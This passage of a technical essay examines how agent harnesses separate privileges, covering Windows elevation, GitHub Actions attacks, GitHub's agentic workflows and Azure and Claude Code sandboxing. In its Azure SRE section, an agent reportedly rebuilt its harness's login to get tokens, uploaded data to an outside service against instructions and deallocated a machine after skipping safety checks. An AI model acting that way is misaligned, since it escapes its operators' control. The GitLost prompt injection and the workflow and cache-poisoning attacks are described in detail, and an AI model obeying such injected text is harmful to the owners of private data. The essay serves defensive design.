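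The design document Microsoft supplied also left the researcher unsure where the boundary was. The researcher assumed that to cross it, an attacker would have to interfere with the hidden account's files, take over one of its processes, or start an elevated program without a prompt. An attack that shows a prompt wouldn't count, even if the program named in the prompt then does something the user didn't expect. Malware can still get administrator rights by persuading someone to approve the prompt.

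A Google Project Zero researcher considers Administrator Protection an improvement on UAC if Microsoft eventually turns it on by default, but thinks Microsoft should have been bolder. The researcher would have preferred a system that grants specific extra rights for particular tasks, and suspects that compatibility with existing programs ruled it out. The researcher still thinks it is safest never to use an administrator account.

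### Where the feature stood in late 2026

Microsoft first released Administrator Protection in an optional update in October 2025. By 1 December it had disabled the feature because of an application compatibility problem. Project Zero thought the problem was unlikely to be related to the bypasses.

The rollout resumed in August 2026, according to Microsoft's *August 27, 2026—KB5120998* (2026). The feature is off by default, and administrators can turn it on through Group Policy or Intune, Microsoft's device management service. It works on the Home, Pro, Enterprise and Education editions of Windows 11, but not yet on Windows Server or Microsoft's cloud-hosted desktops. Most users therefore still have UAC with auto-elevation.

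Microsoft has also changed what it promises about Administrator Protection. In 2025, it advertised the feature to developers as a "new security boundary". An early description, reproduced in the forum tutorial *Enable or Disable Administrator Protection for Admin Approval Mode in Windows 11*, included a commitment to fix reported security bugs. The August 2026 release notes describe the feature as "not classified as a formal security boundary" and give no reason for the change.

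Microsoft was still patching bypasses as vulnerabilities two months earlier. STAR Labs' *Windows Administrator Protection* (2026) lists one, CVE-2026-42829, with a severity of 7.8 out of 10 and no known attacks. If Microsoft stops patching bypasses as vulnerabilities, they could accumulate again, as they did under UAC.

The August update also introduced two features for AI agents. One is a lightweight container for coding agents and model-generated code. It limits access to files, the network and the user interface according to a policy, so someone can decide in advance what to allow instead of answering a prompt each time.

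The other feature, still in preview, lets authorised software attach an agent identifier to a process token. Windows protects the identifier and copies it to any process the agent starts. When one of these processes signs in through Windows' account manager, the sign-in request includes the identifier. UAC's two tokens distinguish an administrator's ordinary programs from elevated ones, but both represent the same person. A service that receives the agent identifier could give the agent fewer rights than the person it works for.

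## GitHub Actions: keeping outside contributors' code away from write tokens

GitHub Actions already gives automated jobs different rights depending on whose code they run. A *workflow* is a file in the repository that lists the jobs and the events that start them, such as a new comment or pull request. GitHub runs each job on a *runner*, normally a virtual machine. *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (Houwing, 2026) cites a GitHub figure of 71 million jobs a day.

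These jobs resemble coding agents in many ways. Open-source maintainers usually want to test a proposed change before reviewing it, which means running a stranger's code. As GitHub Security Lab explains, an attacker can edit the build script, add a hostile test, or add a package that runs commands during installation. The job has internet access, a token for acting on the repository, and often other secrets, such as the credentials for publishing a release. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), everything in a job runs in a single trust domain by default, so a hostile program can look for any secret the job holds.

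### Two workflows for one pull request

Outside contributors can't write to a project's repository, so they copy it to their own account (the copy is called a *fork*), change the copy and open a pull request. Projects usually test pull requests with the `pull_request` trigger, which uses the workflow file from the proposed change, so the contributor can change even the commands the job runs. GitHub therefore gives these jobs a read-only token and withholds the project's other secrets, as GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains.

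That also prevented maintainers from automatically labelling or commenting on outside pull requests. In 2020 GitHub added a trigger called `pull_request_target`, which runs the project's own version of the workflow with a write token and secrets. It suits jobs that never run the contributor's code. For jobs that have to run the code and then write something, GitHub introduced `workflow_run`, which starts one workflow when another finishes:

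```
WORKFLOW 1 (pull_request)              WORKFLOW 2 (workflow_run)
builds and tests the change --file-->  reads the result,
read-only token, no secrets            comments on the pull request

write token, secrets
```

Workflow 1 is the worker and workflow 2 the monitor. They communicate through an *artifact*, a file that workflow 1 saves before it exits.

In GitHub Security Lab's example, the artifact contains the pull request number because `workflow_run` doesn't supply it. Workflow 2 converts the text to a number before using it, so an attacker can't inject a command. The attacker can still supply the number of somebody else's pull request. Here that only puts a comment on the wrong pull request, but it would be a serious flaw if workflow 2 merged pull requests. OpenSSH's monitor had the same flaw when it accepted a user name from the worker instead of using the one it had already checked.

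GitHub Security Lab acknowledges that using two workflows and an artifact adds overhead. Some existing actions also don't work under `workflow_run` until someone changes them to accept the information that it doesn't provide. Many maintainers looked for a way to do everything in one workflow.

### The read-only default of February 2023

Tokens were also too powerful in workflows that didn't involve outsiders. At first, a workflow's token could change almost anything in the repository. GitHub (2021) let developers set separate permissions for code, issues, packages and so on, but kept read and write access as the default.

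On 2 February 2023, GitHub (2023) made the token read-only by default for new enterprises, organisations and repositories. Existing ones kept their old setting, which avoided breaking their workflows but did not protect them. Nearly five months later, GitHub (2023) reported that a significant number of workflows still had full write access without needing it, and released a tool that monitors a workflow and recommends the minimum permissions. A harness developer could similarly monitor an agent's tool calls to see which permissions it needs before removing the rest.

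From 1 March 2021, GitHub treated workflow runs triggered by Dependabot, its bot for updating the outside packages a project uses, as if they came from a fork. It did this because a compromised package might otherwise steal the project's secrets. GitHub (2021) warned that any of these workflows that tried to write to the repository would fail. Maintainers who needed a write token or secrets could switch to `pull_request_target`, so the restriction, though sensible, pushed some of them towards a more dangerous trigger.

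Compatibility also delayed a fix to pull request approvals. Workflows could approve pull requests, which was enough to satisfy a rule requiring approval before a merge. According to Houwing, GitHub added a setting to prevent this in 2022 but still allowed workflow approvals by default. Under that default, the same person could write a change and have a workflow approve it.

### Privileged workflows that ran a stranger's code

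GitHub Security Lab coined the name *pwn request* for an attack on workflows like this one, shortened from GitHub's documentation:

```
on: pull_request_target        # write token and secrets
steps:
  - uses: actions/checkout@v6
    with:
      ref: ${{ github.event.pull_request.head.sha }}
  - run: make test
```

The checkout step downloads the contributor's code, which is harmless until it runs. Then `make test` runs commands from a file the contributor wrote, with access to the project's token and secrets. Leaving out the secrets doesn't make this safe, because the write token is still in the runner's memory.

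Developers often write such workflows because their tests need a secret, for example to download packages from a private registry. Apache's *Important Security Information for GitHub Actions* says the trigger's name also "created a trap for many users", who took the trigger for a safer version of `pull_request`.

GitHub Security Lab described the problem in 2021, but it persisted. Sysdig's *Dangerous by default* reports that Sysdig researchers gained access to dozens of open-source projects, including some from MITRE and Splunk, through insecure workflows. Datadog Security Labs calls the breach of Nx, a build tool, the most visible attack through this trigger. According to The Hacker News, a penetration-testing company later scanned about 30,000 high-impact repositories for workflow flaws and found more than 300 that it considered fully exploitable by an attacker with only a free GitHub account.

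Some maintainers run the privileged workflow only after somebody with write access has labelled the pull request "safe to test". An attacker can still push new code after the label is added and before the job starts. Designs from the research literature that bind an approval to the exact bytes approved would prevent this.

In June 2026 GitHub changed the checkout action so that version 7 refuses to fetch a fork's code in the most common forms of the attack. GitHub (2026) planned to add the check to older supported versions a month later. The check doesn't cover code that a workflow fetches with an ordinary `git` command, or workflows triggered by comments. Maintainers who need the old behaviour can set `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout`, which GitHub named so that reviewers would notice it.

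GitHub also decided to block `pull_request_target` by default in public repositories. It postponed the start from 2 November to 2 December 2026 and scheduled two trial blocks of two hours each so that maintainers could see what would break (*pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026). Before that, GitHub only recorded which runs the rule would have stopped. Projects can still allow the trigger for particular workflows, and private repositories aren't affected.

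Attackers can also get commands into a privileged job without supplying any code files. Some workflows paste the title of a pull request or the text of a comment straight into a shell script, and the shell runs any command in it. In *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means*, Owen (2026) summarises a report in The Register about at least 83 posts containing commands, sent to 61 public repositories, most of them within 43 minutes on 1 September 2026. Researchers at Radware found evidence that the commands ran in two cases, but couldn't tell whether anyone had altered code.

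Of the older attacks, this is the most similar to prompt injection, but it has a cleaner fix. A developer can pass the title to the script as a separate value, which the shell won't treat as a command.

### Files that the privileged job trusted

Splitting the work between two workflows fails if the privileged one trusts what it receives. GitHub Security Lab considers it safe for that workflow to read a test-coverage figure from an artifact and post it as a comment. But running a program that workflow 1 built from the pull request would be a vulnerability, because the attacker's code would then run with the write token.

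The Actions cache was a less obvious route. Workflows save downloaded packages and other files there so that later runs finish sooner. Until June 2026, an outsider could exploit it in three steps:

1. Get code to run in a workflow that outsiders can trigger and that uses the main branch's cache.
2. Save tampered files to that cache.
3. Wait for a trusted workflow, such as a scheduled build, to restore the files and run them with the project's production secrets.

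Houwing recounts that in 2024 the researcher Adnan Khan showed this worked even from a workflow with no secrets and a token that could only read the repository, because the job could still write to the cache.

Attackers used the technique that December against Ultralytics, a popular computer vision library. They opened a pull request from a branch whose name contained a command, and a workflow inserted the name into a shell script, which ran the command. They used this access to poison the cache. The project's release workflow restored the cache and built two releases containing a cryptocurrency miner. The attackers then uploaded two more malicious releases with a publishing token that nobody had revoked.

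GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced a fix eighteen months later. When somebody without write access can trigger a workflow that uses the main branch's cache, the workflow can now read the cache but not change it. A job that tries to save files to the cache logs a warning and continues. Some projects lose the benefit of caching until their maintainers add a separate, trusted workflow to fill the cache.

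An agent harness has the same flaw if a session without credentials can change a package cache or memory file that a session with credentials will load. An inventory of a restricted agent's write access should therefore include every file it can change that a later run will load.

### tj-actions and the rights of third-party code

Workflows rely heavily on actions written by other people. A line such as `uses: tj-actions/changed-files@v45` downloads an action and runs it with the job's permissions. The part after the `@` is usually a version tag, and whoever controls the action's repository can move the tag to different code.

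In March 2025 attackers compromised `tj-actions/changed-files`, an action that lists the files a change affects. They pointed many of its version tags, including old ones, at a malicious commit. According to the security advisory reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the new code read secrets from the memory of the runner's process and printed them in the job's log, which anyone can read if the repository is public.

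The attack probably began with another action, `reviewdog/action-setup`. Houwing writes that its compromise most likely exposed the personal access token of the bot that maintained tj-actions, which was far more widely used. CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, reports that the reviewdog compromise lasted less than two hours on 11 March.

More than 23,000 repositories used `changed-files`. Of these, 218, or about 1%, leaked secrets, according to Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories*. Some of the others had run their workflows before the attackers changed all the tags. Most of the leaked secrets were GitHub tokens that expire within 24 hours, which limited the damage without anyone having to notice the attack in time. The leaked credentials for Docker Hub, npm and AWS were a more lasting danger.

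Keeping secrets away from forks didn't stop this attack, because projects had added the action to their own trusted workflows. Egress control might not have helped either. Security Affairs' *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files was compromised in supply chain attack* reports that StepSecurity, the company that discovered the compromise, found no evidence that the code sent secrets to a remote server. Printing them in the public log was enough to expose them. GitHub tries to mask secrets in logs, but code can print them in another form. An agent's transcripts and comments can leak secrets in the same way, so network rules alone won't prevent every leak.

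A developer can avoid moved tags by naming the full hash of a commit, which identifies code that can't change. This needs care, because researchers at Chainguard showed in 2023 that a commit in a fork can appear to belong to the original action. A hash only fixes the version, so a developer who pins malicious code keeps running it. Giving each job fewer secrets would limit the harm, but GitHub (2026) still described secrets as scoped to a whole repository or organisation, and said this made them difficult to use safely.

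### How GitHub Agentic Workflows applies the split

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs coding agents such as Claude, Codex and Copilot inside Actions. A maintainer describes a task in ordinary language, such as sorting new bug reports, and a compiler turns the description into a standard workflow file. GitHub released a public preview in June 2026. It made the feature generally available on its Free, Team and Enterprise plans on 28 October (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*).

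The designers assume that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will abuse whatever channels it has. They therefore extend the two-workflow split, as GitHub's *Security Architecture* sets out:

```
AGENT JOB              DETECTION JOB           WRITE JOBS
read-only token  --->  examines the     --->   open an issue,
saves requests         saved requests          comment or pull request
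for changes            no write access         scoped write tokens
```

While the agent runs, it can read the repository but can't change anything on GitHub. To propose a change, it calls a tool that saves the request in an artifact. GitHub calls these requests *safe outputs*. Once the agent has finished, ordinary code filters the requests. It checks that the workflow's author has allowed each kind of operation and that the agent hasn't exceeded a limit, such as three pull requests per run. It also checks the content and can remove secrets and web addresses.

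A detection job then checks the proposed changes for leaked secrets and malicious code. It uses a second agent, normally the same AI engine with security instructions, and the workflow's author can add conventional scanners. If the job finds a threat, the workflow stops before anything reaches the repository. The second agent reads text that an attacker may have influenced, so it could also be vulnerable to prompt injection. It has no write access, but an attacker who persuaded it to approve a malicious change would get past its check.

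Finally, a separate job applies each approved request with only the permissions it needs. The job that adds a comment can write to issues but not to code. The job that opens a pull request needs write access to code, but somebody still has to merge the changes it proposes.

The agent also holds no secrets. It runs in a container that can reach the internet only through a firewall that allows listed domains. A proxy outside the container adds the credential for the AI service, and a gateway holds the credentials for MCP tools. Both are credential brokers. GitHub cautions that the proxy doesn't authenticate callers inside the agent's container. Hostile code there may therefore be able to use the AI service through the proxy without seeing the credential.

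GitHub had to compromise on isolation because coding agents rely on compilers and other tools from the host machine, and many break in a bare container. Its designers gave the agent read-only access to much of the host's file system and hid selected parts, instead of building a second set of tools inside the container.

GitHub says safe outputs require one extra job. The detection job adds a second, which involves another model run. The write jobs start only after the agent has exited, so the agent can't open a pull request, see the project's tests fail and correct its work in the same run.

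The compiler addresses two of the older weaknesses by replacing version tags with commit hashes and, in its default strict mode, rejecting workflows that give the agent write permission. An agentic workflow triggered by pull requests also blocks forks unless its author allows them, according to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*.

### GitLost and the danger of read access

A published attack got around these protections without breaking the split. Levi's *GitLost* describes how, in July 2026, researchers at Noma Labs, part of a company that sells security for AI agents, made an agent publish the contents of a private repository. Their workflow started when somebody assigned an issue (a bug report or request), and it let the agent read the issue, post a comment, and read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

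The researchers opened an issue in a public repository, posing as a sales executive who had just met a customer. After an automation assigned the issue, the agent read the `README.md` files from a public repository and a private one, then posted both in a public comment. The model had guardrails against such requests, but the researchers got past them by adding the word "Additionally".

The agent never needed a write token, because posting a comment was a permitted safe output. The attack worked because the agent could read private data and post it publicly. Read-only access protected the repository from changes but not from disclosure, and a filter for passwords or hostile links would not normally stop an ordinary paragraph from a README.

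Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) puts much of the blame on the workflow's configuration. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, the researchers say the flaw can't be fixed in code. They seem right about the model's tendency to follow a stranger's request, but too pessimistic about the leak. If the agent's token had covered only the public repository, the same issue would not have exposed any private data.

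GitHub's documentation also describes a filter that removes content from untrusted authors before the agent's GitHub tools return it. In public repositories, the filter by default admits only content from owners, members and collaborators. This should make attacks like GitLost harder, but anyone whose workflow answers strangers' bug reports may need to relax the filter so that the agent can read them.

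Workflow authors can also bypass the protections. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) reports that they don't cover write permissions an author grants directly, or custom jobs added to the workflow. A custom job that runs the agent's code with a write token would recreate the pwn request, except that the untrusted code would come from the agent instead of an outside contributor.

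## Azure SRE Agent: taking credentials and policy out of the agent's reach

GitHub could base its agentic workflows on a split that Actions already had, but Microsoft had to split an agent that was already in use. Azure SRE Agent looks after software running in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. When an alert arrives, the agent reads logs and runs commands to try to find the cause, and it can also make changes such as restarting a server. By March 2026, Microsoft had deployed more than 1,300 of these agents on its own services and credited them with mitigating over 35,000 incidents.

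That August, Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal explained what went wrong during a year in production and how Microsoft rebuilt the agent (*If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, 2026).

### A layout inherited from coding assistants

In the first design, the harness, its tools, its credentials and the code the model wrote all shared one machine, so that code could use the machine's network connection, files and identity. Microsoft traces this layout to coding assistants, which usually have a developer watching. But an operations agent may start work because an alert fired at night, with nobody there to notice a mistake.

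Checks inside the harness couldn't make up for this. Many harnesses use *hooks*, which inspect each command before it runs, but the agent can read, change, stop or bypass a hook that runs on the same machine as the model's code.

### Four incidents without an attacker

During an early test, the agent had to open a pull request, but its short-lived GitHub token expired. It read the harness's source code, worked out how the harness logged in to GitHub, and rebuilt the procedure. It then asked a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens to disk, including one for getting more tokens. The harness was supposed to decide which credentials the agent received, but no boundary separated the agent from the harness's code and login process.

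On another occasion, an alert included a screenshot and the agent had no tool for reading images. It found a free text-recognition service on the internet, uploaded the picture and read the reply. The picture was only a test image, but the agent could have uploaded a customer's data the same way. The agent's instructions prohibited the upload, but there was no egress control to block it.

The agent also came across a credential that a customer had committed to a repository. It repeated the credential in its investigation report, then stored it in memory with a reminder not to use it. The credential was now in two more places that nobody would think to check when replacing it. The system lacked a boundary between the tool's output and the model that would have removed the credential before the model read it.

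The remaining incident involved a right the agent was meant to have. Before deallocating a virtual machine (shutting it down and releasing its hardware), the agent was supposed to complete five safety checks. It had finished three when the logging service failed. The agent should have stopped, but it matched the situation to a remembered case where deallocation had been safe, and went ahead. The command took a path that the approval policy didn't cover, and nothing outside the agent required proof that all five checks had passed.

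These examples show what the design allowed but not how likely such incidents were, because Microsoft chose them and doesn't say how often they happened. None involved an attacker, but an attacker could cause similar incidents through the material an operations agent reads. *Security boundaries in agentic architectures* (Ubl and Arora, 2026) gives the example of a server log that contains, among ordinary errors, a false notice that the billing service has moved. The notice includes a "diagnostic" command that would upload the machine's SSH key and cloud credentials. Anyone who can get a server to log text of their choosing may be able to place instructions where the agent will read them.

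### A separate machine for the model's code

Microsoft moved the tools and the model's code out of the harness's machine:

```
TRUSTED RUNTIME            MICROVM                   PROXY
harness, model, --call-->  tools and   --handle-->   checks the handle,
policy          <-result-  model's code              adds the credential

|

v

GitHub, Azure, others
```

The runtime counts as trusted because Microsoft controls its code. The model it calls can still follow injected text, so the harness has to treat each proposed action as untrusted.

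Each agent has its own *microVM*, a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. Microsoft preferred this to a container because containers share the host's kernel, and a kernel bug could let hostile code out. Inside the microVM, the agent can start programs and change files. It can't touch the code that sets policy or fetches credentials, because that code runs on a different machine and the two machines communicate only through structured requests. The microVMs run on a Microsoft service that can save a machine's memory and disk, shut it down and resume it later, according to InfoQ (2026). An investigation can therefore pause without keeping a machine running.

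According to Microsoft, a proxy that the agent can't modify blocks outbound traffic by default, so an upload to a text-recognition site would fail. But customers may have to turn this protection on themselves. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent network integration (preview)* states that the agent can reach any internet address by default, and its *Configure Network Controls* lists "Unrestricted" as the default setting. A separate Microsoft security page describes the proxy as limiting traffic to known services. These statements are hard to reconcile, so an administrator should check the setting before relying on it.

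Tighter settings also cause problems. Many firewalls filter by numeric address, and GitHub's addresses change often. Microsoft therefore provides switches that let traffic to GitHub and package registries bypass the customer's firewall, and describes them as a transitional tool. In the preview, connectors, which link the agent to other services, always bypass the customer's network. If a firewall blocks a source of evidence, the agent reports the failure and continues the investigation without that evidence. Commands to private Kubernetes clusters (groups of machines that run containers) also have a 60-second timeout and a 512 KB output limit.

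### One git push through the proxy

The tools in the microVM still have to log in to other services. Git needs access to GitHub, for example, and Azure's command-line tool to Azure. Any script or package in the microVM could reach a credential stored there. Blocking unknown destinations doesn't solve this, because a thief would use a stolen GitHub token on GitHub, which the agent must be able to reach.

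Microsoft put a credential broker in the network path. Git asks for a credential in its usual way but receives a *handle*, a string that is useless anywhere except at the proxy. A push then works like this:

1. The harness starts a tool call to push one branch.
2. Git sends the push with the handle in place of a real credential.
3. The proxy checks the handle against four limits.
4. If the request passes, the proxy replaces the handle with a short-lived GitHub credential and forwards the push.
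5. GitHub's reply goes back to Git without the credential.

| Limit | What the handle permits | What the proxy refuses |
|---|---|---|
| One call | The `git push` now running | A push from a later tool call |
| One destination | The repository `organizationA/repoB` | `repoC`, or a public code snippet on GitHub |
| One operation | Pushing the approved branch | Changing the repository's settings |
| One use | The push itself | A replay of the same request |

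A handle is close to the unforgeable ticket that Hardy wanted for the compiler. OpenSSH's worker could likewise request a signature without getting the key, but only after its developers changed the program. The proxy works with unmodified tools, which is a considerable advantage when an agent uses dozens of them.

The limit to one branch looks hard to enforce. GitHub's tokens can be restricted to a repository but not to a branch, so the proxy presumably has to inspect each push. Microsoft doesn't explain how the proxy enforces the limit.

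Hostile code in the microVM might also use the handle before Git does. Microsoft's *Security Overview* says files persist between tool calls in the same conversation, so an attacker could plant a script that runs during a later push. That script could push the wrong commit, but only once and only to the approved branch.

The broker also addresses the GitHub login incident, because tokens are now issued and renewed outside the microVM. Hiding the harness's source code would not have been enough, since GitHub publishes the login procedure that the agent rebuilt. It would also keep the agent from reading that code to investigate its own faults. In March 2026, Mehta described how the agent had investigated a fault in its caching by searching logs and reading its own source code.

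Microsoft's security page is less clear than the August account about where the real token goes. It states in one place that the credential service issues a short-lived token to the tool's process, and in another that tool code never handles tokens. Only the second statement is consistent with the rule that credentials never enter the microVM.

### What a broker can't stop

A program that can't steal a credential may still be able to misuse it. Ubl and Arora point out that code behind a broker can make unexpected requests for as long as it runs. Microsoft's four limits allow far fewer such requests, but they would still permit a push of sabotaged code to the approved branch. They would also permit a request to deallocate the wrong virtual machine if the harness had approved that machine as the target.

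A broker is fairly easy to add to an existing agent because the harness and tools can stay where they are. With only a broker, however, the model's code would still share a machine with the harness and could interfere with its policy checks. Ubl and Arora recommend using a broker and a separate machine together. They work for Vercel, which sells both, but the GitHub incident supports their recommendation.

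Brokers also can't protect secrets that arrive as data. Azure's command-line tool can return a storage key on request, and a log can contain a password in plain text. The broker treats both as ordinary parts of a reply. Microsoft is internally testing a filter that removes secrets from tool output before the model reads it. This would have helped with the customer's credential, provided the filter recognised it. However, the output still reaches the microVM first, where hostile code could copy a secret and send it to any destination the proxy permits.

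A secret that gets past the filter may stay stored for a long time. Microsoft says it discards raw query results, but the *Security Overview* explains that summaries and excerpts stay in the conversation history until somebody deletes them. Memory files also persist across sessions.

The broker itself accumulates valuable secrets. In November 2026, Microsoft announced connections to Amazon's and Google's clouds that avoid storing a permanent key by using *identity federation*, in which the other cloud accepts proof of the agent's Azure identity. Federation only works where the other service supports it. The recommended connection to Atlassian's project-management tools still uses an API token that stays valid until somebody revokes it.

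### Deciding which changes may go ahead

As of the August account, Microsoft let the agent read freely, required a person to approve every change, and blocked deletions. These rules treated restarting a disposable test machine the same as restarting a critical one. Microsoft worries that people who approve every step are still operating the system "one click at a time". Windows users had much the same complaint about UAC prompts.

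It isn't always obvious which commands make changes. A request for Azure spending data only reads, but it uses the HTTP method normally used to submit data, so in one Microsoft guide, the agent runs it through its tool for write commands.

The documented policy is looser than the one in the August account. Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* describes an Autonomous mode that approves requests automatically, and *Getting started with Azure SRE agent and some success stories* (msandbu, 2026) still listed that mode as an option in October. Any user can add a rule that skips approval for a particular tool in one conversation. An administrator can write a hook that overrides even a global ban, though the system logs each override.

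Rules based on command names also leave gaps. A pattern that blocks `az` deletion commands in the shell doesn't cover a Python script that deletes the same resource, so an administrator has to write a separate rule for Python. Microsoft says its own controls had a similar gap, since closed, that let the agent perform a blocked action through a channel that bypassed the hooks.

To allow more changes without approval, Microsoft is building a guard outside the agent's reasoning loop. The guard scores each proposed action on the operation, its target and the evidence for it. Low-risk actions with current evidence go ahead, while actions on critical targets or with weak evidence wait for a person's approval. Microsoft calls this the least settled part of the design.

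The guard should have stopped the deallocation, because two of the five checks were missing. But the guard needs evidence from a source other than the agent's own report, or the agent could pass by inventing a check. For a fixed procedure like this one, ordinary code could count the completed checks and withhold the handle until there were five. OpenSSH's monitor likewise rejects requests that come too early in a login. A model's judgment would then be needed only for changes without a written procedure.

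Customers can avoid much of the problem by giving the agent no permission to make changes. A Microsoft guide describes sending web servers' logs, performance figures and records of configuration changes to a store that the agent can read. The agent recommends a fix, and staff carry it out. According to the guide, a good diagnosis depended less on the model than on the evidence available to it. This leaves more work for the customer's staff, who have to decide in advance what to collect.

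### When colleagues share an agent

Members of a team usually share one agent but have different rights. If the agent can restart production servers, a member who can't might ask it to, which makes the agent a confused deputy. That member could also influence the agent indirectly, by telling it something that it saves to shared memory and acts on when an administrator next uses it.

Microsoft's remedy is to look up the caller's role before the model starts work:

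- Readers can observe the agent but not direct it.
- Users can chat with it but not change its shared behaviour.
- Operators can manage shared settings but not approve high-privilege actions.
- Administrators can approve those actions or delegate the authority to do so.

The role determines which tools, memory, credentials and network destinations the session has. The environment may give the caller fewer rights than usual, but the agent must never add any. Restricting the session this way is safer than telling the model who may do what, because injected text can't add a tool that the session lacks.

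Ubl and Arora apply the same idea to individual tools. They suggest giving a support agent a tool that can look up only the current customer's records. If the tool accepted a customer number, injected text could get the model to supply another customer's.

The documentation shows how hard it is to limit the agent to the caller's rights. The agent has its own Azure account and, according to Microsoft's security page, tries an operation with that account first. If the account lacks permission, the agent asks to use the caller's credentials instead. When the agent's account has more rights than the caller, only the role check prevents the caller from exceeding their own rights through the agent. Msandbu adds that an agent's sub-agents all share its identity, so splitting a task between them doesn't by itself reduce the rights that any of them has.

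A preview that Microsoft announced in November 2026 avoids this difficulty. Developers who use its container service can start a debugging session in which the agent works with their own Azure identity. The agent sees only what they can see, so they can't use it to gain extra access. It can't change anything, and Microsoft deletes the sandbox when the session ends. But the design needs somebody present, so the agent can't respond to an alert at night when nobody is working.

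Other new features make the caller harder to identify. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent* (2026) announced access through Teams and Slack and cooperation with other teams' agents. A request may now come from another agent, so Microsoft has to track who started it. Logs may not show this either. In Amazon's cloud, for example, the session name in the audit log identifies the agent but is the same for every investigation.

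### Flaws on the trusted side

Moving policy and credentials out of the agent's reach makes the service that holds them a more attractive target. MITRE's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) records a flaw in the agent's gateway, published in April, that let an attacker without an account obtain information over the network. Lutra Security's *Azure SRE Agent Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) lists a second flaw, from 6 August, in which a missing authorisation check let someone with limited access gain more rights. The second flaw scored 9.9 out of 10 for severity, which INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62830* (2026) classes as critical.

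Both records list an official fix and no proven exploit code. As described, neither flaw required the attacker to influence the model. Microsoft's account of the redesign came out two weeks after the second one and mentions neither flaw.

According to the account, an MCP server could expand what it offered after a customer had approved it, and the protocol had no way to detect the change. Microsoft says it has closed this gap as well. A harness can save the tool list at approval and compare it at each later connection, but that won't reveal a server that keeps the same list and changes what its tools do.

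Microsoft doesn't report how the redesign affected speed, what it cost or how much engineering time it took, and it gives no attack success rate for either design. It says only that microVMs start quickly enough for interactive use. Its announcements since August don't appear to include any measurements either. Ubl and Arora argue that separate machines can be economical, because a harness spends most of its time waiting for the model while generated code runs in short bursts, but they don't give figures. An obvious first test would be to replay the four incidents on both designs, with and without injected text.

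## Claude Code and Cowork: choosing what runs inside the sandbox

Microsoft could move its agent's tools to another machine because the agent works on cloud services anyway. Anthropic's Claude Code works on a developer's own computer, using the files, compilers and tests already there. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work, also needs the user's files. Anthropic therefore had to decide which parts of each product to put inside a sandbox. *How we contain Claude across products*, which Anthropic published in May 2026, explains those decisions and describes several failures.

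### Approving each action

At first, Claude Code could read files freely but needed approval to change a file, run a shell command or use the network. Anthropic considered this workable because most users were developers who could judge the risk of a shell command. Within weeks, users developed approval fatigue. They approved about 93% of the prompts.

As with Windows elevation prompts, the approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later, more direct test by Anthropic, a coding study of 1,053 paid testers in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

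The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users, and some may have rushed. But even if real users were three times as careful, they would still approve most dangerous commands.

Users pay more attention when Claude asks them to approve a plan. They reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of them probably just want a different approach, but they seem to read the plan. A harness developer could therefore ask users about a few large decisions instead of many small ones.

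Many developers avoided permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered a whole interpreter, such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed.

### A sandbox around shell commands

In October 2025 Anthropic introduced an operating-system sandbox for Claude Code's shell commands, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. A sandboxed command can read most of the computer but can write only to the project folder and a few other places. It has no network access until somebody allows a domain. The operating system enforces these limits while the command runs, so Claude Code doesn't have to ask before running each one, and the number of permission prompts fell by 84%.

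Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why the sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. If an attacker gains control of the agent, open network access would let the agent send out the user's SSH keys, and unrestricted file access would let it escape the sandbox and then reach the network. To restrict the network, a proxy outside the sandbox handles all of the agent's internet traffic and checks each domain.

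The 84% figure measures convenience, and Anthropic doesn't say how many attacks or accidents the sandbox stopped. Fewer prompts may also improve security if people read the remaining ones more carefully.

The sandbox has several gaps, which Anthropic lists in its current documentation:

- It is off by default.
- It covers only shell commands. Claude's file tools, local MCP servers and hooks run outside it.
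- Commands inside it can read credential files unless the user blocks them.
- If it can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it. OpenSSH on Linux behaved the same way until July 2026.
- Claude can ask to retry a failed command outside it. The user or a classifier usually decides, but an existing rule that allows the command also approves the retry.

Administrators can make Claude Code refuse to start without the sandbox, and can turn off the retries. Other users may not realise how little the sandbox covers. The University of Vermont warns that the most common mistake is to assume it restricts everything Claude reads. Pi's developers feared this kind of misunderstanding when they decided against a partial sandbox.

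Users can also *mask* a credential, which gives the command a placeholder that works like one of Microsoft's handles. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to insert the real value. On macOS, Claude Code can mask environment variables but not credential files, so it blocks those files instead. Tools that depend on them then stop working inside the sandbox.

A sandboxed command can also cause harm through the files it writes, because programs outside the sandbox may load them later. Claude Code therefore stops sandboxed commands from changing its own settings, Git hooks (scripts that Git runs automatically), shell startup files and some editors' settings folders. Rules that allow writing elsewhere can't override this protection. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that programs outside the sandboxes of Cursor,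 Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity had trusted files that sandboxed agents had written. GitHub's shared cache had the same weakness.

A list of protected files will probably never be complete, because any new editor or plug-in may load its own files. Developers can put the whole Claude Code process in a container or virtual machine, which also confines its file tools, hooks and MCP servers. But the project folder usually stays writable, so Anthropic advises people to review it after an unattended run.

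### A classifier in place of the user

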